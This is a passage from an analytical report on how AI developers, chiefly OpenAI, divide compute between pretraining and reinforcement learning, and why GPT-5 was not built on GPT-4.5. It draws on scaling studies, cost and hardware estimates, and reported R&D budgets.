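A chess model's pretraining loss closely predicted how well it would play after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. If the pattern holds for much larger models, GPT-4.5's lower loss would have made it a better starting point for RL than the base model OpenAI used for GPT-5.

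### A case in which RL's share falls again

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, November 2026) reaches a different conclusion. It simplifies each stage of training enough to calculate progress with equations. In pretraining, a one-layer network learns which features of its data carry information. A second one-layer network then uses those features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, the second network gets a correction after every decision, though some corrections are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if it makes every decision correctly.

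A network that must get six decisions in a row right to earn a reward succeeds 1.6 per cent of the time if it guesses at random (0.5^6). It succeeds 26 per cent of the time at 80 per cent accuracy per decision, and 74 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy. This is why RL starts slowly from a weak model, and why a little supervised training first helps so much. The team saw the same effect in a real language model with 1 billion parameters. Without supervised training before RL, the model's reward stayed near zero for a while, but with some, the model improved quickly.

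Pretraining again took the largest share in the best split of the budget. RL's share first rose as the budget grew, as in chess, but then fell. The likely reason is that Patel and colleagues also let spending on supervised fine-tuning vary. In their equations, longer fine-tuning raises the accuracy that RL eventually reaches, so a developer with a large budget should spend more on it. The chess team kept fine-tuning fixed, so any compute that did not go to pretraining had to go to RL.

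The result depends on how many of the corrections are wrong. The more that are, the more of the budget should go to RL, which in this model always receives accurate rewards. The calculation also treats correct examples as free, whereas a real developer has to pay people to write them or find another source. One-layer networks are too simple to predict the right split for a company like OpenAI, but they do give a reason not to treat the rising share in chess as a general law.

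### Curves with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on much larger language models. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total and varied the RL while keeping the pretraining fixed. The researchers wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from its early part, as developers already do for pretraining. In the longest test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its performance closely followed the curve they had extrapolated from an earlier stage.

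The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula for the curve:

performance = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is performance before RL, C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that performance approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent and has a ceiling of 70 per cent, and B is 1. It scores 50 per cent at C_mid, 66 per cent with ten times as much RL, and just under 70 per cent after another tenfold increase. Each tenfold increase adds a similar amount in the middle of the curve but almost nothing near the top, so someone who saw only the middle could easily mistake it for a straight line that keeps rising.

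Larger models had higher performance ceilings in these experiments. According to the survey, one that uses 17 billion parameters at a time matched the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. For a developer who has already pushed a small model close to its ceiling, the best way to get more out of RL is to use a bigger model, which requires more pretraining.

A developer with a limited RL budget, however, has to trade model size against the amount of training. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using the same RL compute for each. Larger models use more compute per token, so the largest made far fewer attempts and received far fewer updates than the smallest. The best choice depended on the budget, how attempts were scored and which test was used at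 the end, and Wilhelm and Kao do not claim a general rule.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

When OpenAI released o3, it said that RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that o3 had used ten times as much RL training compute as its predecessor. Toby Ord accepts that the trend exists, but disagrees about how much compute each step of improvement requires.

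In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord claims that a model needs 10,000 times as much RL to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. The claim is based on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show its AIME score rising as compute increases a hundredfold. The score climbs from about 33 to 66 per cent when the compute goes into RL, and from about 20 to 80 per cent when it goes into thinking for longer on each question. RL's line is about half as steep, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases to get the same gain.

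Later models seem to fit the rule. On a chart from the launch of o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the AIME score from about 26 to 88 per cent. Ord finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, which is what the rule predicts for ten times as much RL. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not said so, and a better base model or better training methods could have the same effect.

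Ord compares RL with pretraining through a longer chain of estimates. Two earlier studies estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining between GPT generations. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, it needs a millionfold increase to match that pretraining. Ord's explanation is that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from RL as from predicting text. In pretraining a model learns something from every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

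Benchmark scores allow a rough check on whether pretraining produced larger gains than RL for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4o on AIME and, according to the hardware estimates, used between 3 and 15 times as much training compute. That implies a gain of roughly 20 to 50 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 17 for RL in o1. The comparison is loose because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, and exam gains are not equally hard to achieve at every score level. But it is consistent with Ord's view that RL was not the more powerful method for each multiplication of compute. RL was still better value for money because multiplying its compute cost so little.

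If Ord's figures are right and a GPT generation takes two tenfold increases in pretraining or six in RL, then *b* is a third of *a* in the simple model above. RL should then get a quarter of the budget, well above the 1 per cent that developers used to spend on it. A quarter is close to the range from the chess experiments, but both calculations are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

To assess what RL adds to a model, Ord compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which probably share a base model. For answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. RL was cheap for Anthropic to add, but the extra tokens cost money every time the model is used.

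GPT-5 seems to depend on thinking in the same way. With little or no reasoning, it scores 67.3 on GPQA, according to Price Per Token, slightly below GPT-4.5's result. With high effort, it scores 85.7. The extra thinking was affordable because GPT-5's output tokens cost a fifteenth as much as GPT-4.5's.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that if a model can solve a problem at all, letting it think for longer is often more efficient than doing more RL. It also agrees that RL makes harder tasks solvable largely by making longer outputs useful. Its main objection is that the evidence for the factor of 10,000 is thin, because Ord had to estimate the slopes in the o1 charts from a handful of points.

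The slope can also change with the training recipe. In the experiments that produced the curves with a ceiling, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Those runs were much smaller than o1's, so the same factor may not apply to OpenAI. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the budget, and Epoch AI thinks better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

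If the slope were doubled, a GPT generation would need a thousandfold increase in RL compute instead of Ord's millionfold one, and RL's best share in the simple model would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. RL alone still could not replace pretraining, because a thousandfold increase would be far too expensive once RL compute already matched pretraining compute.

Epoch AI also doubts that the cost of thinking will remain a burden, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 outperformed o3 with 50 to 80 per cent fewer output tokens. Ord would count that as a gain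 from RL equivalent to about three times as much thinking. Ord and Epoch AI therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether such gains can continue at a tolerable price.

### What open models add

Ivanov's study of open models found that among models with the same pretraining loss, performance improved over time about half as fast as it did among the best open models. This suggests that other improvements matter about as much as lower loss does.

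The half of progress that came after pretraining includes gains from better fine-tuning, distillation and longer thinking as well as RL, so it doesn't measure the effect of RL alone. The estimate also doesn't show how much compute each half took. Post-training was a very efficient use of compute if developers got half of their progress from it with a tenth of their compute, but not if it took most of their compute. The estimate is evidence against the views that RL merely polishes what pretraining has produced and that pretraining no longer matters, but it isn't enough to determine how to divide a budget.

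### From small models to OpenAI's choice

The largest RL runs in the chess study used about 10^20 FLOP, and the lowest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is more than a million times that. The longest language-model experiment used 100,000 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5. A best share of 28 per cent at the smaller scale could be 10 or 60 per cent at GPT-4.5's scale. Chess is also a single kind of task with perfect scoring, whereas OpenAI wanted a model that could write software, answer medical questions and talk to hundreds of millions of people.

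The more general finding, that a stronger base model gains more from RL, is more likely to apply to other models. It held in chess, in mathematics and in the experiments with larger language models, despite their very different set-ups, because a model that succeeds more often has more successes to learn from. On this evidence, giving GPT-4.5 enough RL would have produced a better reasoning model than giving the same amount to a smaller model.

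If GPT-4.5 was about five times as large as GPT-4o, as AI Futures Project guessed, a fixed RL budget would have paid for about a fifth as many attempts with it as with GPT-4o. The studies of the best split between pretraining and RL also count the full cost of both, but by late 2024 OpenAI had already paid to pretrain GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It only had to decide which base model to use next and whether to train a new one. With RL still a small part of the budget, many quick experiments on a cheap base model could produce a better product by August 2025 than a few slow ones on a strong base model, even if the strong base model would eventually have led to the better product.

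## Practical limits on a larger model: serving cost, hardware, data and time

By about September 2024, OpenAI had probably finished pretraining GPT-4.5, and the company already knew how to turn a base model into a reasoning model. It never released a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5. The best explanation is that GPT-4.5 was slow and expensive to run on the servers OpenAI had, which raised the cost of both RL and serving the finished model, and the company wanted a better product to sell within months. A shortage of text and the reported failures of training runs better explain OpenAI's separate decision not to pretrain an even larger model for GPT-5.

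### What a reasoning GPT-4.5 would have cost to use

Customers pay for a reasoning model's hidden chain of thought as output, as Willison notes, so each answer from a reasoning GPT-4.5 would have cost far more than one from GPT-4.5 itself. The table shows what two jobs would cost at three models' prices per million tokens. The first is an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of output, most of them reasoning. The second is a programming task with 40 steps, in which the model reads 50,000 tokens at each step, or 2 million in all.

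| Model | Input price | Output price | 10,000-token answer | Reading for the programming task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75.00 | $150.00 | $1.50 | $150.00 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $2.50 |

The last column ignores the discounts, which can be large, for text the model has just read. Even so, few people would pay GPT-4.5's prices for routine programming. Subscriptions would have had the same problem, since someone who asked for 20 of the long answers a day would use $900 worth of output a month on a $200 plan.

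These are the prices OpenAI charged, and its own costs may have been much lower. Suppose GPT-4.5 used 830 billion parameters for each token, a fairly high guess. Reading a million tokens would then take about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 running at 60 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed could do that in 23 minutes, for about 77 cents at $2 an hour. The input price of $75 must therefore have covered much more than computation. OpenAI may have had to reserve many chips for a model that few people used, or it may have set the price high to limit demand.

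OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 from the API is better evidence. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency. Techzine reports that a spokesperson said the company was phasing out GPT-4.5 to prioritise future models. Some customers would have paid to keep it. One developer wrote in the forum thread about the withdrawal that the model was "far far better" and worth a higher price. OpenAI turned such customers away even at $150 per million tokens, which suggests that it had more valuable uses for the chips.

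### Why distillation was only a partial solution

As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI could have distilled a large reasoning model into a smaller one for customers to use. So serving cost alone would not have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 to reason.

Distilling GPT-4.5 into a smaller model would have removed the cost of serving GPT-4.5 to customers, but not the cost of running it during training. A large model has to learn to reason before a smaller one can learn reasoning from it, so OpenAI would first have had to train GPT-4.5 with RL on attempts that GPT-4.5 itself generated. A faster model can supply starting examples but not all the attempts, because RL reinforces a model's own successes.

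The cost was probably manageable. Ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each total 100 billion tokens, which would cost $15 million at GPT-4.5's output price and $1 million at GPT-5's. OpenAI would have paid less than its list price, and even $15 million is small compared with the several hundred million dollars that pretraining GPT-4.5 may have cost.

Training time is harder to reduce with money. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives GPT-5's speed as 122 tokens per second, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 14 minutes. If a training run has to wait for one such attempt before each of 1,000 updates, generating the attempts alone takes nine and a half days. A model that writes a fifth as fast would need 47 days. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but do much less to speed up each one. A developer can shorten the wait by starting the next attempts before the update is finished,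 but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself.

OpenAI could have accepted a single 47-day run, but RL takes trial and error. Ten trials, each a tenth as long as the full run, would add another 47 days if each depended on the result of the last. Epoch AI's argument about experiments is stronger than the argument about serving cost because this delay would occur whether or not customers ever used the large model.

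OpenAI could also have distilled GPT-4.5 into a smaller model before any reasoning training, then done the RL on the smaller model. If it did some of this for GPT-5, GPT-5's weaker recall of facts suggests that much of GPT-4.5's factual knowledge did not transfer.

### Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks

How slowly GPT-4.5 ran depended on the hardware. The argument that it was too big for eight-chip servers and better suited to Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks starts from an estimate of its size.

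Vladimir Nesov assumes that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, that the model uses an eighth of its parameters for any one token, and that such a model trains most efficiently on 120 tokens per active parameter. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token then gives 6 × *N* × 120*N* = 5 × 10^26, where *N* is the number of active parameters. *N* is therefore about 830 billion, and the model has nearly 7 trillion total parameters. The chips must hold all of them in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. This takes about 7 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

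| System | Chips | Memory (terabytes) | Systems needed to hold 7 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | 11 |
| B200 server | 8 | 1.5 | 5 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 13.7 | 1 |

Splitting a model across servers slows it down, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results many times for every token and the links between servers are much slower than those inside one. Each conversation in progress also takes up memory, and the amount grows with the length of the text, so a long chain of thought leaves room for fewer conversations at once.

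That matters because the conversations share the cost of the chips. Suppose GPT-4.5 ran on 12 H100 servers, enough to leave a little spare memory. The 96 chips would cost $192 an hour at $2 each. If the model wrote 30 tokens a second for each of ten users, it would produce about 1.1 million tokens an hour, at $178 per million. With a hundred users at the same speed, the cost would fall to $18 per million. Real systems serve different numbers of users at different speeds, but the example shows how the same model can be too expensive to run on one system and affordable on another. A GB200 rack would have almost 7 terabytes of memory left for conversations, and all 72 of its chips share one fast network.

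The weak point is the estimate of the model's size. If GPT-4.5's training compute was 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of the hardware-based range, Nesov's other assumptions give 3.3 trillion parameters, which would fit on six H100 servers or three of the newer B200 servers. There is also no size at which a model stops working on small servers. OpenAI served GPT-4.5 to paying customers, and with enough servers it could also have trained the model with RL, though slowly and inefficiently.

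Google and Anthropic were less exposed to this problem. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that Google had been linking its own TPU chips within and across racks since 2017. They also report that Anthropic ran most of the training and serving of Claude Opus 4.5 on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, whereas OpenAI had not deployed any TPUs by November 2025. If hardware held back a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, the limit was specific to OpenAI's use of Nvidia's servers, and other companies could have built large reasoning models sooner.

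The new racks came online in significant numbers only around the middle of 2025. Nesov thought at the time that GPT-5 might be a reasoning model of GPT-4.5's size running on them. After OpenAI released a much cheaper model, Nesov concluded that the company probably did not have enough working racks to train such a large model with RL until late 2025. This explanation fits the dates, although Nesov reached it after the earlier guess failed.

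A general shortage of chips explains less. Suppose OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 RL equal to a tenth of its pretraining FLOP, and that, as Nesov estimates, RL did a quarter as much useful arithmetic per hour as pretraining. The run would have taken between 34 million and 158 million H100-hours, or about two to nine weeks on 100,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. Transformer cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to serving users. If so, the run would have used more than a third of the rest. That would have been a large commitment but a possible one, unless the model's size made RL far less efficient than Nesov estimates.

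Chips have remained so scarce that OpenAI has had to choose between products. In 2026 it decided to close its video app Sora, partly to free capacity for a new model code-named Spud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*.

### Two years of preparation and a shortage of text

In April 2025, three of the people who built GPT-4.5 recorded a conversation with Altman about the work. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of summary notes with quotations, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team prepared for about a year before the main run and did large trial runs to find problems early. The model designers and the computing system designers started working closely together six to nine months before the run began. The project took hundreds of people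 and "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

OpenAI's team still started the GPT-4.5 run with unresolved problems. Hardware failed often at first, as new generations of chips tend to, but the failure rate dropped as the team came to understand the system. The run also crashed for no obvious reason, perhaps once in hundreds or thousands of steps. The team voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the widely used software on which OpenAI had built its training program. The run used a part of the code that most programs never reach. Fixing the bug solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

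Training across several clusters had been enough for GPT-4.5, but the team said that another tenfold increase would require a system that could keep running through many more hardware failures. OpenAI therefore could not have started a larger successor to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and finished it by August. This is strong evidence about why GPT-5 did not have a larger base model. It has less to do with RL on GPT-4.5, because the difficult pretraining run was already over.

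The team also said that text had become scarcer than computation. "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce," one of them said, in Deciphr AI's transcription. The remark was about how good a model OpenAI could pretrain, so it is compatible with the hardware argument. A company can have enough chips to pretrain on all the good text it has but too few to serve the resulting model to everyone, or to generate billions of tokens with it during RL. The team expected progress to come from learning more from the same text, through many improvements of 10 or 20 per cent each, and said that people still learn far more efficiently than any current algorithm.

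GPT-4.5's training data was also getting old. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, almost two years before GPT-5's release and 11 months before GPT-5's cutoff. OpenAI could have trained the model further on newer text, as it appears to have done with the base of GPT-4.1, but that would have added another step to the work on a very large model.

RL data was scarce too, but a collection of problems built for o3 would mostly have worked for GPT-4.5. A stronger model needs harder problems, since it learns little from ones it always solves, but GPT-4.5 failed most of the AIME questions and so had plenty left to learn. A shortage of problems limits how much RL any model can receive, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the available RL to a smaller model.

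### Reports of failed pretraining runs

SemiAnalysis claimed in passing, in a 28 November 2025 article about Google's chips, that OpenAI had completed no successful, widely deployed full-scale training run since GPT-4o. It gave no source and did not say which runs had failed or why.

The Information had already reported trouble on 20 November, the date given by Xpert.Digital, in an account of an internal memo by Altman. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, OpenAI had struggled to make progress in pretraining, which led it to focus more on reasoning models. During GPT-5's development, some improvements stopped working as the model got bigger. A new model, code-named Shallotpeat, was meant to fix bugs in the pretraining process. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information also wrote in a later column that OpenAI had "recently struggled" with pretraining. SemiAnalysis may have had its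 own sources, but its claim came eight days after the memo story and cannot safely count as independent confirmation.

The detail about improvements that stopped working is plausible. Developers test changes on small models because large runs cost too much to repeat, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or make it worse. GPT-4.5's developers said they had been surprised by how differently parts of their work scaled.

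Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came closest to confirming the trouble in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview published on 1 December. He said the company had spent the last half year "supercharging" its pretraining and "building that muscle", which would put the start of the effort around June 2025, about two months before GPT-5 came out. This suggests that OpenAI's pretraining had been weak, but Chen did not say that any run had failed. In February, he had called GPT-4.5 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*). The two statements are compatible if GPT-4.5 succeeded and a later effort ran into difficulty. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in another SemiAnalysis article, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, say that OpenAI has since overcome its pretraining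 issues, but they do not explain what those issues were.

Tests of how much OpenAI's models know about events in different months also offer some indirect support. They suggest that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all derive from the same original pretraining run. If so, GPT-4.5 was the only new flagship base model that OpenAI released in the year and a half after GPT-4o. Disappointing results from newer runs could explain this, but so could a decision by OpenAI to put its chips and researchers into RL.

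OpenAI reportedly tried and failed to pretrain a better base model for GPT-5. If so, that would explain why GPT-5 had an old or modest base, but not why OpenAI passed over GPT-4.5. The failures would have made GPT-4.5 a more attractive starting point, since it was finished and predicted text better than any other model OpenAI had. OpenAI's decision not to use it is explained instead by how slow and expensive it was to run.

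### The pressure to release something soon

Competition made slowness a greater disadvantage, above all in coding, where GPT-4.5 did little to close the gap with Anthropic. On one version of Aider's polyglot test, a set of exercises in several programming languages, GPT-4.5 scored 44.9 per cent, compared with 60.4 for the much smaller reasoning model o3-mini. GPT-5 later scored 88 per cent, and OpenAI introduced it to developers as its "best model yet for coding and agentic tasks". In agentic tasks, a model takes many steps by itself and often rereads long files, so GPT-4.5's prices were most prohibitive for this work, even though the market wanted it.

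Every leading company turned to reasoning at about the same time. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, explained why in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, saying that a new technique often comes with an "overhang" of compute, data and efficiency improvements that developers have not yet used. OpenAI went from previewing o1 in September 2024 to releasing o3 in April 2025, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had reasoning models within months. A company that spent half a year getting RL to work on a very large model would have fallen behind competitors who were making quick gains on small ones.

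Transformer argues that OpenAI could have waited another year and released a larger GPT-5, but was under too much pressure to wait. In the Core Memory interview, however, Chen said that releasing small updates to get ahead of a competitor for a few weeks is not a sustainable way to do research, and that OpenAI had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, when pretraining was going well and the bet was unpopular. As an executive, Chen has reasons to play down the influence of competitors, but the dates support the claim of an early bet. OpenAI got its first promising results in RL for reasoning in mid-2023, long before GPT-4.5's disappointing release, so market pressure can explain why it applied the method to a small model first, but not why it had developed the method.

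Only 161 days passed between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but if pretraining ended in September 2024, OpenAI had the larger base model for about 11 months before GPT-5 came out. That was long enough for one RL run, even a slow one. It was probably not long enough to work out how to do RL well on a model of that size, train it, make it safe to release and find the hardware to serve it to all ChatGPT users, while the smaller models were improving every few months.

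## Experiments, teacher models and the rest of the research budget

GPT-5's final training run may well have been smaller than GPT-4.5's, but final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other development work, and the total grew while the company was developing GPT-5. OpenAI has never published how it divided this total between pretraining and RL, so outsiders can't tell whether the budget moved from one to the other.

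### What OpenAI spent

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of OpenAI's released models at 9.6 per cent of that, or a little under $500 million. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of this, since the midpoint of the hardware estimates of its cost is about $390 million. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data (training data written by a model).

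The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that The Information and the New York Times later described. They list $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for running them for customers, and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". The figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. Epoch AI adds training and research together because the boundary between them is unclear. Even if research is excluded, the final runs took about a sixth of the $3 billion for training.

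The amortised $1 billion is the weakest part of the estimate. Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years in the accounts, and the reports say only that OpenAI used "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years and therefore doubles the figure to $2 billion. If OpenAI used four years, the same method gives $4 billion for research and $7 billion in total, and the final runs' share falls to about 7 per cent. But the 2024 charge may also include some of the previous year's spending, in which case doubling it gives too high a figure. With no adjustment, the total is $4 billion and the share is 12 per cent, so final runs are a small part of the budget under all these assumptions.

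OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and reportedly lost a lot of money, which Epoch AI considers consistent with spending about $6 billion on compute.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with their estimates of what the final training runs cost.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
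|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the leaders can skip some experiments by copying what already works, but three companies are too few to tell.

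Anthropic may follow the same pattern. It spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan's December 2026 disclosure. A run of that size would cost only about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

These shares are in dollars, and Denain and Wu warn that shares in FLOP may differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. If final runs take 10 per cent of the money but do twice as much arithmetic per dollar as the rest of the budget, they account for 18 per cent of the FLOP.

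### The increase in 2025

OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, according to projections from The Information that Epoch AI used. Final training runs could explain the whole increase from 2024 only if they cost about $4.5 billion in 2025, nine times as much as the year before. No published estimate of GPT-5's cost comes close to that. If the projection was roughly right, OpenAI almost certainly spent more on experiments and other development work in 2025 than in 2024.

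R&D probably grew more in computing power than in spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. R&D took about half of the company's compute in 2025 and, judging by the spending figures, about three-quarters in 2024. Applying those shares to the year-end totals gives roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents for R&D in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, about three times as many.

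The annual totals are only indirect evidence for Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5. They cover everything OpenAI worked on, including video, and the 2025 total includes almost five months after GPT-5's release. Work on GPT-4.5 also began about two years before its release, so part of its cost falls in 2023. The totals are much better evidence that OpenAI's research budget grew than that GPT-5 took a larger share of it than GPT-4.5 had.

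### Pretraining and RL in the experiments

Of the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent outside its final runs, RL would have taken $900 million if its share was 20 per cent and $2.7 billion if its share was 60 per cent. The difference of $1.8 billion is almost four times the cost of all OpenAI's final runs that year.

The final runs of 2024 are weak evidence about which figure is closer. The top of Epoch AI's range for the RL compute used on an early reasoning model is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cost about $20 million under the usual assumptions, or about $80 million if RL uses chips a quarter as efficiently as pretraining. Either amount is less than 2 per cent of the R&D budget, but OpenAI may have spent far more on learning how to do that training.

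No published figure for 2025 or 2026 divides OpenAI's R&D compute between pretraining and RL. The closest statement is from Mark Chen, who rejected claims that OpenAI was neglecting basic research. He said that long-term, foundational research accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", according to the press story *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. That research could include work on either method, so his statement doesn't show how compute was split between them.

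OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some detail about RL but does not compare it with pretraining. In August 2026, the company placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model. In the following week, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, and the allocation to RL on other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI can evidently move a lot of compute between projects within a week, so a split measured in one month might not hold in the next. For part of that summer, most Astra-class RL runs tested safety and security improvements, so compute labelled as RL can also serve another purpose.

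There are a few guesses for other companies. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis article (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), puts post-training at around 5 per cent of pretraining compute for the Chinese developer Qwen, and probably at less than 5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. The article does not explain how it arrived at these estimates. If they are right, not all leading developers had moved their training compute to RL by the time GPT-5 came out.

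The reports of failed pretraining runs at OpenAI make its budget even harder to infer from its products. If a company spends heavily on a new base model and then abandons it, no released model reflects that spending. If its next product uses an older base model with more RL, the company will seem to have lost interest in pretraining. Chen's remark that OpenAI spent the second half of 2025 rebuilding its pretraining suggests that the company was still putting substantial resources into it. RL could therefore have produced most of the improvement between releases without taking most of the research budget.

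Some spending could reasonably be counted as RL, data production or both. Kourabi and Patel report that developers save the records of models' attempts in RL and reuse them in later training, including mid-training. An RL experiment can therefore also produce text that the next model is trained to predict.

### GPT-4.5 as a possible teacher

A similar problem arises when one model helps to train another. At GPT-5's launch, according to an automatic transcript on Coconote, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3 to create a synthetic curriculum that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could. He did not mention GPT-4.5 in that passage or say how much of GPT-5's training data came from o3.

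The claim that GPT-4.5 served as a teacher model is based on inference. In *GPT 4.5*, Lambert wrote that OpenAI had been using the model internally to help train others. He thought the newest version of GPT-4o was probably distilled from it, because developers commonly distil from their strongest model. He also suggested that a later reasoning model could be distilled from one built on GPT-4.5. This would have been sensible, and SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic did something similar with Claude 3.5 Opus, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it trained GPT-5 this way.

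Suppose GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and helped to teach GPT-5. Suppose also that GPT-5 used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, and the same amount for RL, for a total of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the result changes with the share of GPT-4.5's training compute that is counted toward GPT-5. In the last column, that share is also subtracted from GPT-4.5's total.

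| Share charged to GPT-5 | GPT-5's total (FLOP) | RL's share of GPT-5's total | Left for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 × 10^25 | 50% | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| A tenth | 9.6 × 10^25 | 40% | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| All | 2.8 × 10^26 | 14% | 0 |

The same GPT-5 training can come out as using less or more compute than GPT-4.5, depending on how much of the teacher model's compute is counted toward GPT-5. If none or a tenth of it is counted, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. The two are equal at 31 per cent. If all of it is counted, GPT-5 used more, and most of its compute went to pretraining.

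How much of GPT-4.5's training cost to count toward GPT-5 depends on the question. OpenAI had already paid for GPT-4.5 when it decided how to build GPT-5, so using it as a teacher added only the cost of running it. In a study of that decision, almost none of the training cost belongs to GPT-5. A newcomer who could not reproduce GPT-5 from scratch without a teacher of that size would have to pay for the whole training run. If ten models had benefited equally from GPT-4.5, it would be reasonable to count a tenth of the cost toward GPT-5.

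OpenAI used data from smaller models in GPT-4.5's post-training. If a model's training budget includes some of what was spent on its teacher models, GPT-4.5's budget should also include some of what was spent on those smaller models.

### One base model for several products

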